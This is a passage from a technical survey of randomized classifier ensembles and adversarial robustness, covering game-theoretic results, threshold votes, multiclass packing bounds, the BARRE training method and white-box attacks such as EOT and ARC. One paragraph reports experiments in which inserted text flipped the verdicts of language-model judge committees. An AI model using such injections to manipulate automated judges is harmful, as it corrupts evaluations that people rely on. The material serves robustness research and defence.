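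At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider members with parallel boundaries. Suppose that on a number line one member answers "class 1" between −1 and 1, and another does so between −2 and 2. To fool the first member about a point of class 0, an attacker must move the point into the interval between −1 and 1. This also fools the second member, whose region contains that interval. For a point of class 1, any change that takes the point outside the larger region also takes it outside the smaller one. Whenever the attacker can fool each member separately, a single change can fool both, so the gap is 0 everywhere and the random rule cannot beat the better member.

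The argument works for any set of members whose regions are nested. Spam filters that compute the same score but use different cutoffs are a common example. An attacker who gets a message past the strictest filter they can beat also gets it past all the more lenient ones. Randomizing the cutoff therefore protects no better than the best fixed cutoff, at least against an attacker who knows how the score works and is limited only by the budget.

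### What game theory guarantees

The matching penny gap applies to existing ensemble members. Two game-theoretic results concern whether a defender who can choose from a large set of classifiers should randomize at all. Both treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

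Pinot and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which both players use fixed strategies, under three assumptions:

- There are two classes, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere in the input space.
- Each classifier answers according to the sign of a continuous function.
- The attacker pays a penalty, which is a weight λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of inputs changed or the average distance moved.

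The reason is clearest when the attacker is penalized for the share of inputs it changes. The attacker then changes only inputs that the classifier would otherwise get right and that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. In a strip on each side of the boundary, this replaces the inputs of one class with inputs of the other. The best classifier for the attacked data therefore reverses the original classifier's answers in those strips, and once the defender switches to it, the old attack is no longer optimal.

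Without a penalty, the theorem fails. Pinot and colleagues give the example of two classes whose inputs form two equal bell curves along a line. An attacker who faces no penalty can push every input towards the other class by the full budget, even when this cannot cause an error. The midpoint between the curves remains the best boundary, so neither player has a reason to change strategy. Any positive penalty removes this equilibrium.

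Their second theorem, under the same assumptions, pairs any fixed classifier with a second one that is best for the data produced by the best attack on the first. Choosing randomly between the two gives a strictly lower penalized risk than using the first alone, provided the second has a small enough weight. When the penalty is on the share of inputs changed, that weight must be below both λ and 1 − λ. Keeping it below λ ensures that the penalty for a change that fools only the second classifier exceeds the attacker's gain. Keeping it below 1 − λ limits the damage from the second classifier's mistakes on unchanged inputs.

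They illustrate this with a drawing in which an attack on a straight boundary succeeds on eight points. Adversarial training bends the boundary, which prevents five of these successes but creates four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between the straight boundary and a second classifier with equal probability leaves two points where the attack always succeeds and nine where it succeeds half the time, an average of 6.5 successes.

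The theorem is weaker than the slogan "randomization matters" suggests, because it shows only that a mixture beats the classifier it starts from. Some other fixed classifier might beat that mixture. The theorem also gives no minimum improvement. As the penalty shrinks, the second classifier's permitted weight shrinks towards 0, so the mixture that is guaranteed to do better becomes almost the same as the original classifier.

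Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when the players can randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, show that one does, at least approximately, without requiring a penalty. In their example, the data lies at three points on a line, with half at 0 in the negative class and a quarter each at −1 and 1 in the positive class. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" below −1/2, and the other does so above 1/2.

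Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can move both positive points to 0, which both classifiers label negative, and the negative point into the region that classifier labels positive. Against an even random choice, the attacker can still move the positive points to 0, but has to guess whether to move the negative point left or right, so the risk falls to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The identity gives the same value, since the gap is 1/2 on half of the data.

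The attacker has to randomize too. If the attacker always moved the negative point to the right, the defender could use the first classifier alone and reduce the risk to 1/2. If the attacker flips a coin between left and right, every choice between the two classifiers has a risk of 3/4, and neither player can improve. But this is an equilibrium only if the defender is limited to these two classifiers. A classifier that always answered "positive" would have a risk of 1/2, which is lower than the mixture's.

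The general theorem allows any number of classes. It assumes that the loss is bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss cannot suddenly jump upward as one moves away from an input. For two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions, the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, meets these conditions if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The theorem also requires closed balls in the input space to be compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space.

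Under these assumptions, the lowest risk that a randomizing defender can approach equals the highest risk that a randomizing attacker can guarantee without seeing the defender's choice. The players can therefore come as close to an equilibrium as they like. An exact equilibrium exists if some distribution over classifiers attains the lowest risk, which always happens when there are finitely many classifiers.

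A random choice is not guaranteed to beat the best single classifier. With a set of nested spam filters, for example, the defender can use the best filter alone at equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues compared random choice with the best single classifier on artificial data, with one class centred at the origin and the other split between clusters centred 3 units to the left and right. They generated ten random linear classifiers and optimized the weights for drawing among them. The best random choice had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier only when the attacker's budget exceeded about 2, which is two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring centres.

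### The weighted majority dispute

A similar result from online learning, where a program makes a series of predictions and learns the right answer after each one, seems to favour random votes outright. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the weighted majority algorithm, which combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The fixed version returns the answer with more total weight behind it, and the randomized version picks each answer with probability proportional to its total weight. After each round, both versions halve the weight of every expert that was wrong.

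If the best expert makes m mistakes, the guarantees are:

- fixed version: at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes
- randomized version: at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average

With ten experts, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the limits are about 56 and 32.

Both proofs track the total weight, which starts at n and never falls below the best expert's weight, (1/2)ᵐ. When the fixed version errs, experts holding at least half of the total weight were wrong. Their weights are then halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. Combining the two limits gives (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ, and solving for M gives the first bound.

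For the randomized version, let F be the share of the weight on wrong predictions in a given round, which is also the probability of a mistake. Each round multiplies the total weight by 1 − F/2, which is at most e^(−F/2). Over all rounds, (1/2)ᵐ is therefore at most n times e raised to minus half the sum of the F values. Solving for that sum, which is the expected number of mistakes, gives the second bound. The improvement comes from rounds in which the vote is narrowly wrong, because the randomized version errs only about half the time in those rounds.

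Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, disputed this interpretation in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), arguing that the two bounds assume different opponents. A worst-case bound allows for an environment that chooses cases to hurt the algorithm. That environment can predict every answer the fixed version gives, but the proof for the randomized version assumes it can't see the random bits. If it had a copy of those bits, the better bound would no longer hold. Yudkowsky compared this to playing rock-paper-scissors against a smarter player, where random play wins no more than a third of the time but avoids doing worse. On ordinary problems, with no such opponent and some experts better than chance, the fixed version should make fewer mistakes.

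One commenter tested this prediction in simulations with independent experts. The randomized version did worse on average, and both versions did far better than their bounds.

Yudkowsky also objected to comparing upper bounds, since a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't mean that it makes fewer mistakes. The 2.41 bound is loose. A commenter on a 2012 repost, *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered one expert that is right 59 times in 100 and another that always says the opposite, a case where the bound allows about 101 mistakes in 100 predictions. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth (1996) had already found a fixed algorithm with a better worst-case bound, using sums of binomial coefficients as weights. Another commenter noted that under weak assumptions about the experts, the fixed version also satisfies the randomized version's bound. This holds whenever the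 fixed version makes no more mistakes than the randomized version is expected to make, as is usual for a competent ensemble.

But no fixed algorithm can close the difference completely. The study notes *Randomized Weighted Majority Algorithm* give the standard example, in which one expert always answers 0 and the other always 1. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the better one errs in at most half the rounds. An opponent who knows a fixed algorithm can make it wrong in all of 100 rounds, while the randomized version makes at most about 71 mistakes on average, as long as the opponent cannot see its random choices. Better proofs cannot remove this advantage, though it still depends on an opponent, as Yudkowsky said.

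In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps when the distribution of inputs is known, for the same reason that a random rule cannot beat its best member without an attacker. But he defended worst-case analysis because programmers often don't know what inputs to expect, even when nobody is trying to cause trouble.

Aaronson's example was a string of n bits in which a quarter are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right, and the task is to find out which. A fixed search may have to read n/4 + 1 bits, or 251 for a string of 1,000. A search that reads bits at random needs about four on average. That average is over the search's own random choices, so it holds even for the worst string, which answers some commenters' objection that the comparison is between one method's worst case and the other's average. Yudkowsky replied that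 a programmer who knows something about the likely inputs should use that knowledge instead of randomizing, and Aaronson answered that programmers usually have only a vague idea of what the inputs will be.

Even Yudkowsky's argument allows that randomness could help classifiers under attack, because they face an opponent. Aaronson's point still matters for testing, because the random rule cannot be expected to beat its best member on adversarial examples prepared in advance. Any advantage appears only when the attacker tailors a separate attack to each system, including the random one.

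The online result also doesn't show that a random vote over classifiers beats a fixed one. In the two-expert example, the opponent chooses the correct answer after predicting the algorithm's output. But an attacker on a classifier can only change the input within the budget, and the correct label stays the same.

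## Comparing a random choice with a fixed vote

A random choice that beats every individual member may still be no better than a fixed vote. With two classes, some fixed vote over the same members is always at least as robust as the random member rule against one attack attempt. That vote is often not the majority vote, and the guarantee fails with three or more classes.

### The threshold theorem

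With M equally weighted members and two classes, there are M threshold votes. The k-th vote answers "class 1" when at least k members do, and "class 0" otherwise. With three members, these are the "any one" vote, the majority vote and the "all three" vote. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

random rule's adversarial risk = average adversarial risk of the M threshold votes.

At least one vote must do as well as the average, so at least one is as robust as the random rule. Unless all M votes have exactly the same risk, at least one is strictly better. For equal weights, the proof can go one input at a time:

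1. Take an input of class 0, and let m be the largest number of members that one allowed change can make answer "class 1". The random rule's worst probability of error is m/M.
2. The same attacker can defeat the k-th vote exactly when k is at most m. So m of the M votes fail.
3. For an input of class 1, let m be the largest number of members that one change can make answer "class 0". The random rule again errs with probability m/M. The other M − m members still answer "class 1", so the k-th vote fails exactly when k is greater than M − m. That is again m of the M votes.
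4. At every input, the random rule's probability of error therefore equals the fraction of votes that fail. Averaging over the data gives the result.

The proof works because the same change to the input is best for the attacker against every vote. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to push as many members as possible towards the one wrong label, whatever the vote's threshold. Another way to see this is that drawing a member at random gives each answer with the same probability as drawing one of the M votes at random. Those votes are nested, like spam filters with different cutoffs, so the matching penny gap between them is zero.

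With unequal weights, each vote counts in proportion to the range of thresholds that produce it. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the possible vote shares are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, which gives six different votes. Thresholds from 0.3 up to 0.5 all produce the same vote, so that vote makes up 0.2 of the average. M members can produce up to 2ᴹ − 1 votes. The theorem also covers infinitely many members, such as copies of one model with random noise added. The random rule's risk is then at least the average risk of the fixed votes over all thresholds, so some threshold gives a fixed vote whose risk is no higher than the random rule's.

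### Three members, two classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and all three members label every unaltered input correctly. The table gives each rule's adversarial risk in two situations.

| Rule | One change can fool exactly two members | One change can fool only one member |
|---|---|---|
| Random member | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 |
| "Class 1" if any one member says so | 1/2 | 1/2 |
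| "Class 1" only if all three say so | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first situation, the "any one" vote is right on every input of class 1, because the member that the attacker couldn't fool still answers "class 1". It is wrong on every input of class 0, because the two fooled members answer "class 1" and the vote needs only one such answer. The "all three" vote is wrong on every input of class 1 and right on every input of class 0. The average accuracy of the three votes is 2/3 in the first situation and 1/3 in the second, consistent with the theorem.

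The random rule beats the majority vote in the first situation and loses to it in the second, but in each situation some fixed vote beats the random rule. The same is true of mixtures of the two situations, unless they are mixed equally. If one change can fool two members on a share q of each class and only one member on the rest, the majority's risk is q, the random rule's is (1 + q)/3, and each of the other two fixed votes has a risk of 1/2. The majority is best when q is below 1/2, the other two fixed votes are best when q is above 1/2, and all four rules tie when q is exactly 1/2.

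The best threshold therefore need not be one half, and in two earlier examples a vote with a different threshold can beat the random rule. In the introduction, an attacker could fool three of five members on 70% of inputs and two on the rest, which gave the majority a risk of 0.7 and the random rule a risk of 0.54. If the classes are balanced and equally vulnerable, the four other threshold votes all have a risk of 0.5. In the example with four points and two lines, the random rule had a risk of 1/4, against 1/3 for the best single line. A vote that answers "A" only when both lines do has a risk of 0. It is safe at the upper two class B points because one line always answers "B" there, and at the lowest point because no allowed change fools both lines. The vote that answers "A" when either line does has a risk of 1/2, so the average risk of the two votes is 1/4, the same as the random rule's.

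A vote with an extreme threshold can be robust in an unhelpful way. In the three-member case, the "any one" vote gets every attacked input of class 0 wrong, so it has the same adversarial risk as a classifier that always answers "class 1". Without an attack, the vote is 100% accurate and the constant classifier is 50% accurate. Whether the vote's errors are acceptable depends on the application. An "all three" spam filter would let through all attacked spam but never block a real message, and some mail providers might prefer that to the random rule, which makes both kinds of error. The votes' risks also depend on how common each class is. If only 10% of inputs belong to class 1, the "all three" vote has a risk of 0.1 and the "any one" vote 0.9, while the random rule stays at 2/3 or 1/3.

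Finding the best threshold takes no more attacks than evaluating the random rule. For each input, the designer needs only m, the largest number of members that one change can fool. The k-th vote's risk is the share of the data that is class 0 with m ≥ k, plus the share that is class 1 with m ≥ M − k + 1. A weak joint attack will underestimate m. Choosing the threshold on the same data used to report the result will make the threshold look better than it is.

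The theorem also holds for an attack budget of zero, where it describes ordinary errors, so it holds for any weighted mix of ordinary and adversarial risk. The most robust vote may be less accurate on ordinary inputs, but a designer who expects 5% of inputs to be attacked can always find a threshold vote that does at least as well as the random rule on that mix. The remaining argument for the random rule is that it takes less computation.

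### Guarantees for each rule

The threshold theorem covers votes that count answers, but many ensembles average the members' scores instead. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that averaging can be worse than every member. In their example, two linear classifiers score an input with coordinates u and v as u + v and u − v, respectively, and each answers "class 1" when its score is zero or more. All the data is at two points, both of class 1.

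| Point | Share of data | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | p | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | 1 − p | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each classifier is correct at one point and remains correct there while the attack budget is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The first has an adversarial risk of 1 − p and the second a risk of p. The averaged classifier is wrong at both points, so its risk is 1. The random rule's risk is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. In any ensemble, the random rule's risk is at most that of the worst member.

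We can learn little about attacks from this example, because the averaged classifier is already wrong on the unaltered inputs. At each point, one member is wrong with a score three times as large as the other's, and anyone who measured ordinary accuracy would notice the errors. Counting answers also fixes them, since the "any one" vote is right at both points. Dbouk and Shanbhag themselves caution that the example does not mean fixed ensembles are inherently more vulnerable.

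Their experiments show no such failure. They trained four small MobileNetV1 networks on CIFAR-10, using a method intended for averaged ensembles, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Averaging the four networks' scores gave 80.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.4% under attack. Drawing one of the same four at random gave 78.7% and 48.9%. Four networks trained specifically for random choice reached 79.5% and 49.4%, with a quarter of the averaged ensemble's computation per image. Averaging was therefore slightly more accurate with the same networks, but training for random choice removed most of the difference. However, the attack was designed for random ensembles, so it may have been less effective against the averaged ones.

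A majority vote can also be worse than every member. Suppose an ensemble has three members and the inputs are divided into equal thirds. On each input, a single change fools two members at once, and no change fools the other. The pair that can be fooled is different in each third. Each member then has an adversarial risk of 2/3, as does the random rule, but the majority vote has a risk of 1 because two of its three members can be fooled together on every input.

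The majority's adversarial risk is at most twice the random rule's, with any number of classes, because the factor-of-two bound from ordinary accuracy also applies to altered inputs. The random rule's risk is not bounded by any multiple of the majority's, because the majority's risk can be zero when the random rule's is not.

No attack within the budget can make the majority wrong at an input if members with more than half of the total weight each give the right label for every allowed change. The right label then keeps more than half of the vote, so no other label can match it. This holds for any number of classes, and the members' errors need not be independent. For example, if three equally weighted members are each vulnerable on 30% of inputs and these sets don't overlap, then at every input at least two members are robust. The majority therefore has an adversarial risk of 0, while the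 random rule has the same risk as each member, 0.3.

The condition is convenient because the designer can check each member separately, without looking for changes that fool several at once. However, it requires proof that each member is robust at the input, and a failed attack is not enough to show this. It is also stricter than necessary. If all five members of an ensemble are vulnerable but no single change fools more than two, the majority vote is still safe.

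High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee robustness to attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that Condorcet's jury theorem concerns how often a majority is right and does not by itself establish robustness. Maloyan tested committees of language models that judge other models' answers by majority vote, with an attacker inserting text to change the verdict. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against a single small model, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models. But Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable of the open models, and choosing a committee member at random would also have benefited from the less vulnerable ones, so these figures alone don't show that voting is more robust than random choice.

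### When the classifiers are already rich enough

Some families of classifiers already contain all of their own threshold votes. For two classes, describe each classifier by its region, the set of inputs that it labels "class 1". A threshold vote's region is always a union of intersections of its members' regions. With regions A, B and C, for example, the majority's region is

(A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C).

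If the union and intersection of any two regions in the family are also in the family, every threshold vote is a member of the family. By the threshold theorem, a random choice among finitely many of these classifiers then has a risk no lower than that of some single classifier in the family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot lower the best achievable adversarial risk for such a family.

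Straight-line classifiers are not closed under intersection, because two half-planes usually intersect in a wedge that no single line can produce. This is why a random choice between two lines could beat any one line. Decision trees that compare one feature at a time with a cutoff and can grow without limit are closed under unions and intersections, since these only require larger trees. Trees of limited depth generally aren't. The largest closed family is the set of all two-class classifiers, apart from mathematically pathological ones. When two classifiers in that set both have the lowest possible risk, they are in a matching pennies position on only a negligible share of the data, because otherwise a random choice between them would have lower risk.

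These results are consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which shows only that a mixture beats the classifier it starts from. Other researchers proved that with two classes the best classifier need not be random, but they considered all possible classifiers, not just neural networks of a fixed size. Randomness may compensate for a limit on size, since a larger network can compute a vote over smaller ones. The two-class proof does not establish how much larger the fixed network must be or whether training would find it.

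### Three or more classes

With three classes, a random rule can beat every fixed classifier, including those that are not votes over the rule's members. The simplest example comes from Nicolás García Trillos and colleagues. Three equally common inputs, each of a different class, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With a budget of 1.1, an attacker can move any two of the inputs to the same point, but not all three.

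A fixed classifier gives only one label at a point that an attacker can reach from two inputs with different labels, so it fails on at least one of them. This holds for all three pairs, so a fixed classifier is safe on at most one input, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A random rule can instead give each of the two competing labels with probability 1/2 at each such point. Every input then gets the right label at least half the time, and the risk is 1/2.

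Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build this rule from six fixed classifiers, but two are enough. The first settles every overlap in favour of the lower-numbered class, and the second in favour of the higher-numbered one. Each is safe at only one input, so each has a risk of 2/3. On the class 2 input, an attacker can fool the first by moving towards class 1 and the second by moving towards class 3, but no single move fools both. Any fixed rule for combining the two answers must settle each disagreement one way, so it too is safe at one input at most. The proof of the threshold theorem fails here because the attacker now has two wrong labels to aim for, and which one works depends on how the fixed rule settles the overlaps.

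The random rule has an advantage only within a narrow range of attack budgets. At budgets below 1, the attacker can't move any two inputs to the same point, so a fixed classifier can be safe at all three. Above about 1.15, the attacker can move every input to the centre of the triangle. The probabilities of the three labels there sum to at most 1, so the random rule's risk also rises to 2/3.

### Robustness as a packing problem

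Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* to find out which data sets give randomness an advantage. They consider a finite set of data points and allow any classifier. A group of points is in conflict if they all have different classes and the attacker can move them all to the same place. Two points of different classes conflict when they are no more than 2ε apart.

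A fixed classifier can be safe at no more than one point in each conflicting group. Conversely, if a designer picks a set of points with at most one from each group, some fixed classifier is safe at all of them: it gives each chosen point's label everywhere the attacker can move that point. Finding the best fixed classifier therefore means finding the set with the most data in it, which mathematicians call a set packing problem. Let wᵢ be the share of the data at point i, and let qᵢ be 1 if the classifier is safe there and 0 if not. Then

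1 − lowest adversarial risk = largest possible sum of wᵢqᵢ, where the qᵢ in each conflicting group add up to at most 1.

For random classifiers, the only difference is that qᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, representing the probability of a correct answer at point i under the worst change. This version is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Restricting qᵢ to 0 or 1 makes the problem much harder in general.

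The 2025 paper's main small example is a ring of five equally common points, where each point conflicts only with its two neighbours. A regular pentagon with sides of length 2 produces this pattern for any attack budget from 1 up to about 1.6. In the paper, each point has its own class, but three classes are enough because only neighbours need to differ.

- A fixed classifier can be safe at two points at most, since any three points on the ring include a pair of neighbours. Its lowest risk is 3/5.
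- A random classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. It cannot do better, because each of the five neighbouring pairs adds up to at most 1, and every point is in two pairs, so the five values add up to at most 2.5.

The gap between the best fixed and best random classifier is thus 1/10. A random choice between two very weak members can achieve this gap. One member gives every overlap to the clockwise neighbour, and the other gives every overlap to the anticlockwise neighbour. An attacker who knows which member will answer can fool it at all five points, so each has a risk of 1. But no single change fools both, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives a risk of 1/2, lower than that of any fixed classifier.

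Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a gap requires at least one of three patterns among the conflicts:

- **An uncovered clique:** every pair in a group of points conflicts, but the attacker cannot move the whole group to one place. The triangle is an example.
- **An odd hole:** an odd number of points, five or more, form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours.
- **An odd anti-hole:** an odd number of points, five or more, form a ring in which each conflicts with every point except its two neighbours. With five points this is just another ring of five, so the first new case has seven.

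With two classes, none of these patterns can occur. Conflicts link only points of different classes, so every ring has an even number of points and no three points all conflict with one another. The gap is therefore always zero, which agrees with the threshold theorem.

A pattern makes a gap possible, but whether there is one also depends on how the data is spread over the points. In the ring of five, suppose one point has a share w of the data and the other four split the rest equally. The gap disappears once w reaches 1/3, because a fixed classifier can then protect that point and one other, which together make up at least half of the data. An algorithm can check for the three patterns efficiently, but deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can decide this efficiently on every data set unless P = NP.

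Uncovered cliques cannot occur when the attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, a limit common in image experiments. Under this limit, the attacker can move each input anywhere within a box. If every pair of boxes overlaps, their ranges for any one pixel also overlap in pairs, and intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always share a value. Choosing such a value for every pixel gives an image that the attacker can reach from all of the inputs. The triangle therefore has no counterpart under this limit, but odd holes and anti-holes do.

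The gap can be much larger than 1/10. One example has K equally common points, each of a different class, all √2 apart, with a budget of 1/√2. Every two points conflict, but no three conflict at once. The best fixed classifier is safe at only one point, while the best random one is right half the time at each, so the gap is 1/2 − 1/K. With ten classes, the fixed classifier's risk is 0.9 and the random one's is 0.5. A second construction starts with a ring of five points and repeatedly replaces the whole set with six linked copies. Each round multiplies the number of points by six but the size of the largest safe set by at most four. After three rounds there are 1,080 points, and a fixed classifier can be safe at no more than 12% of them, while a random one is still right half the time. This construction also works under the pixel limit. No example can have a gap above 1/2, because taking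 the random classifier's majority answer at most doubles its risk.

These examples probably have little direct relevance to photographs. Two images, say of a cat and a truck, conflict only if an attacker could turn both into the same altered image within the budget. Researchers usually choose budgets small enough that the correct label doesn't change, so there should be few conflicts. Where there are none, the best fixed classifier and the best random one both have a risk of 0. If a random ensemble of real networks does better than a fixed vote on such data, the cause is more likely to be the limits of the networks or the voting rule than any of the three patterns.

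## Building a random ensemble and attacking it with full knowledge

A random ensemble can beat its best member only if, on enough inputs, an attacker can fool the members separately but not all with the same change. This condition underlies the matching penny gap of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. Ordinary training rarely produces members that meet it, because an attack on one network often works on another. Researchers have therefore designed training methods that make members fail on different changes. The large gain first claimed for such training did not hold up under stronger attacks, but later methods have kept a much smaller gain.

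### Training members to fail on different changes

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem about mixtures into a method called boosted adversarial training:

1. Train a first network by adversarial training.
2. Attack that network on every training image and save the altered images.
3. Train a second network on the altered images in the ordinary way, with their correct labels.
4. For each query, draw the second network with probability α and the first with probability 1 − α. Choose α by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

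In the main results α was 0.2, so the first network classified four queries out of five. The method extends to more networks. Each new one trains on images that fool the current mixture, and adding it multiplies the existing probabilities by 1 − α. Searching for α then takes a lot of computation, because the later networks depend on α and must be retrained for each value tried.

The method trains the second network without attacking it, so that network learns to resist changes aimed at the first network but not changes aimed at itself. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the procedure in 2022 with ResNet-20, a small image network, the second network correctly classified 77.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and none of them under direct attack.

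Their own method, BARRE (2023), attacks the whole ensemble during training:

1. Train a first network by adversarial training.
2. Copy its parameters as the starting point for the next network.
3. For each batch of training images, look for changes that make the random ensemble err, counting the new network as a member.
4. Adjust the new network, but not the earlier ones, to label the altered images correctly.
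5. After every ten passes through the data, recalculate the selection probabilities.
6. After 100 passes, go back to step 2 and add another network.

The natural comparison is with networks adversarially trained independently from different random starting points. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20 networks each way and measured accuracy under ARC, an attack explained below. The difference in accuracy between the random rule and its average member is an estimate of the average matching penny gap, by the identity for the rule's adversarial risk.

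| Five ResNet-20 networks, CIFAR-10 | Average member | Random member rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 42.08% | 45.77% | 3.69 points |
| BARRE | 39.82% | 47.35% | 7.53 points |

BARRE doubled the gap, but its later members were weaker. The fifth was 37.0% accurate under attack, compared with 42.0% for the first. BARRE's net advantage over independent training was 1.6 points, and 0.3 and 0.7 with two larger types of network. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 41.99%, so about 70% of BARRE's improvement over one network came from using five networks. The estimated gaps are probably too large, since ARC can miss joint changes.

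### Setting the selection probabilities

For a fixed set of members, the random rule's adversarial risk is a convex function of the selection probabilities. On each input, the attacker chooses the change that fools members with the largest total selection probability. The risk is the average of these maxima, which makes it convex, so a search that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

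With two members, as shown earlier, the best choice is either an even split or one member alone, so boosted adversarial training gains nothing from its uneven weights. With three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that ten combinations are enough to check:

- one member alone (three ways)
- two members with probability 1/2 each (three ways)
- one member with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each (three ways)
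- all three with equal probability

For larger ensembles, BARRE searches for the probabilities iteratively, starting with equal ones. It attacks the ensemble on every training input and records how often each member errs on the altered inputs. It multiplies each member's error rate by a step size, subtracts the result from that member's probability and moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Then it repeats the process with a smaller step and keeps the best set found.

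Suppose four equally likely members err on 50%, 50%, 50% and 70% of attacked inputs, and the step size is 0.2. Subtracting the step size times the error rate from each member's probability of 0.25 gives 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.11. These add up to 0.56, so the algorithm adds 0.11 to each to bring the total back to 1. The first three members end up with a probability of 0.26, and the fourth, which errs most, drops to 0.22.

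The search approaches the best probabilities only if the attack always finds the worst change, which no practical attack on neural networks guarantees. The search can still identify harmful members. In one test, a method for averaged ensembles had produced five MobileNetV1 networks, and the fifth was much weaker than the rest. The search gave it a probability of zero, and accuracy under attack rose from 48.05% to 48.91%.

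The same paper gives a lower bound on the random rule's adversarial risk that holds for any choice of probabilities. If the members' adversarial risks, sorted from lowest to highest, are R₁, R₂, …, the bound is the smallest of R₁, R₂/2, R₃/3 and so on. For the five BARRE networks in the table, the bound is about 13%. Their actual risk under ARC was about 53%, so a single change still often fools several members.

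### Computing cost

Adding members increases the computation per query for a vote but not for the random member rule. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared four-network ensembles trained with BARRE and with MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their members' scores.

| Networks and rule | Operations per query | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, random member | 81 million | 75.95% | 46.44% |
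| ResNet-20, averaged scores | 324 million | 76.96% | 46.34% |
| ResNet-18, random member | 1.1 billion | 83.54% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-18, averaged scores | 4.4 billion | 85.07% | 52.15% |

The random rule needed a quarter of the computation for nearly the same accuracy under this attack, but lost 1 to 1.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images. It does not reduce training or storage, because the system must have every member ready to be drawn.

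A designer with enough computing power to run the full vote could instead train one larger network. A single MobileNetV1 uses 312 million operations per query and scored 46.22% under ARC, about the same as the averaged ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks. The random rule is most attractive on a device that can store several small networks but has time to run only one.

### Averaging the members' losses

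A white-box attacker wants the input change that gives the random ensemble the highest probability of error. That probability is hard to maximize directly because it rises in jumps. With five members that are equally likely to be chosen, it rises by 0.2 for each member fooled. Between jumps its gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction.

Attacks on a single network avoid this problem by using a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever a step exceeds the perturbation budget, the attack moves the input back to the nearest allowed point.

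Expectation over transformation (EOT) extends this to random systems by averaging over their random choices. Athalye and colleagues first developed it to make adversarial examples that still work after real-world changes to the image. With an ensemble, a white-box attacker can compute the average exactly:

average loss at x′ = Σ wᵢ × (loss of member i at x′)

Pinot and colleagues attacked their mixtures this way. They also tried averaging the members' scores before computing the loss and kept whichever change caused more errors.

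An attack that maximizes the average loss may not fool as many members as possible. Suppose an input is at the origin of a plane and the attacker can move it by up to 1 unit. One member errs once the horizontal coordinate exceeds 0.8, and the other errs once the vertical coordinate does. Moving 1 unit right fools the first member, and moving 1 unit up fools the second. No allowed move fools both, because the nearest point where both err is 1.13 units away. The best attack therefore succeeds half the time.

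An attack on the average loss moves diagonally instead, since that brings the input closer to both boundaries. It ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where the average loss is at its maximum but both members are still narrowly right. If the members' scores are 0.8 − u and 0.8 − v, the average cross-entropy is 0.648 at that point and only 0.585 at (1, 0), where one member errs.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a general version of this for ensembles of two-class linear classifiers. Each step of the averaging attack is the same as a step of PGD against a single auxiliary linear classifier, which combines the members and may not resemble any of them. In their counterexample, two members have exactly opposite gradients, so the average gradient at the starting point is zero and the attack never changes the input, even though there is a change that would fool one member.

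More computation doesn't solve the problem. Against one ensemble from boosted adversarial training, the averaging attack left 61.10% accuracy when run once and 62.95% with ten random restarts. Accuracy rose because the attack kept the change with the highest average loss, and a higher loss did not mean more errors. A training method can also defeat this attack merely by making the members' gradients point in different directions, without making the ensemble any harder to fool.

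### Attacking one member at a time

ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers, is the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed to avoid this failure. For two-class linear members it works as follows:

1. Start from the original input and take the members in order of weight, heaviest first.
2. Calculate the distance to the current member's boundary and the most direct way across it.
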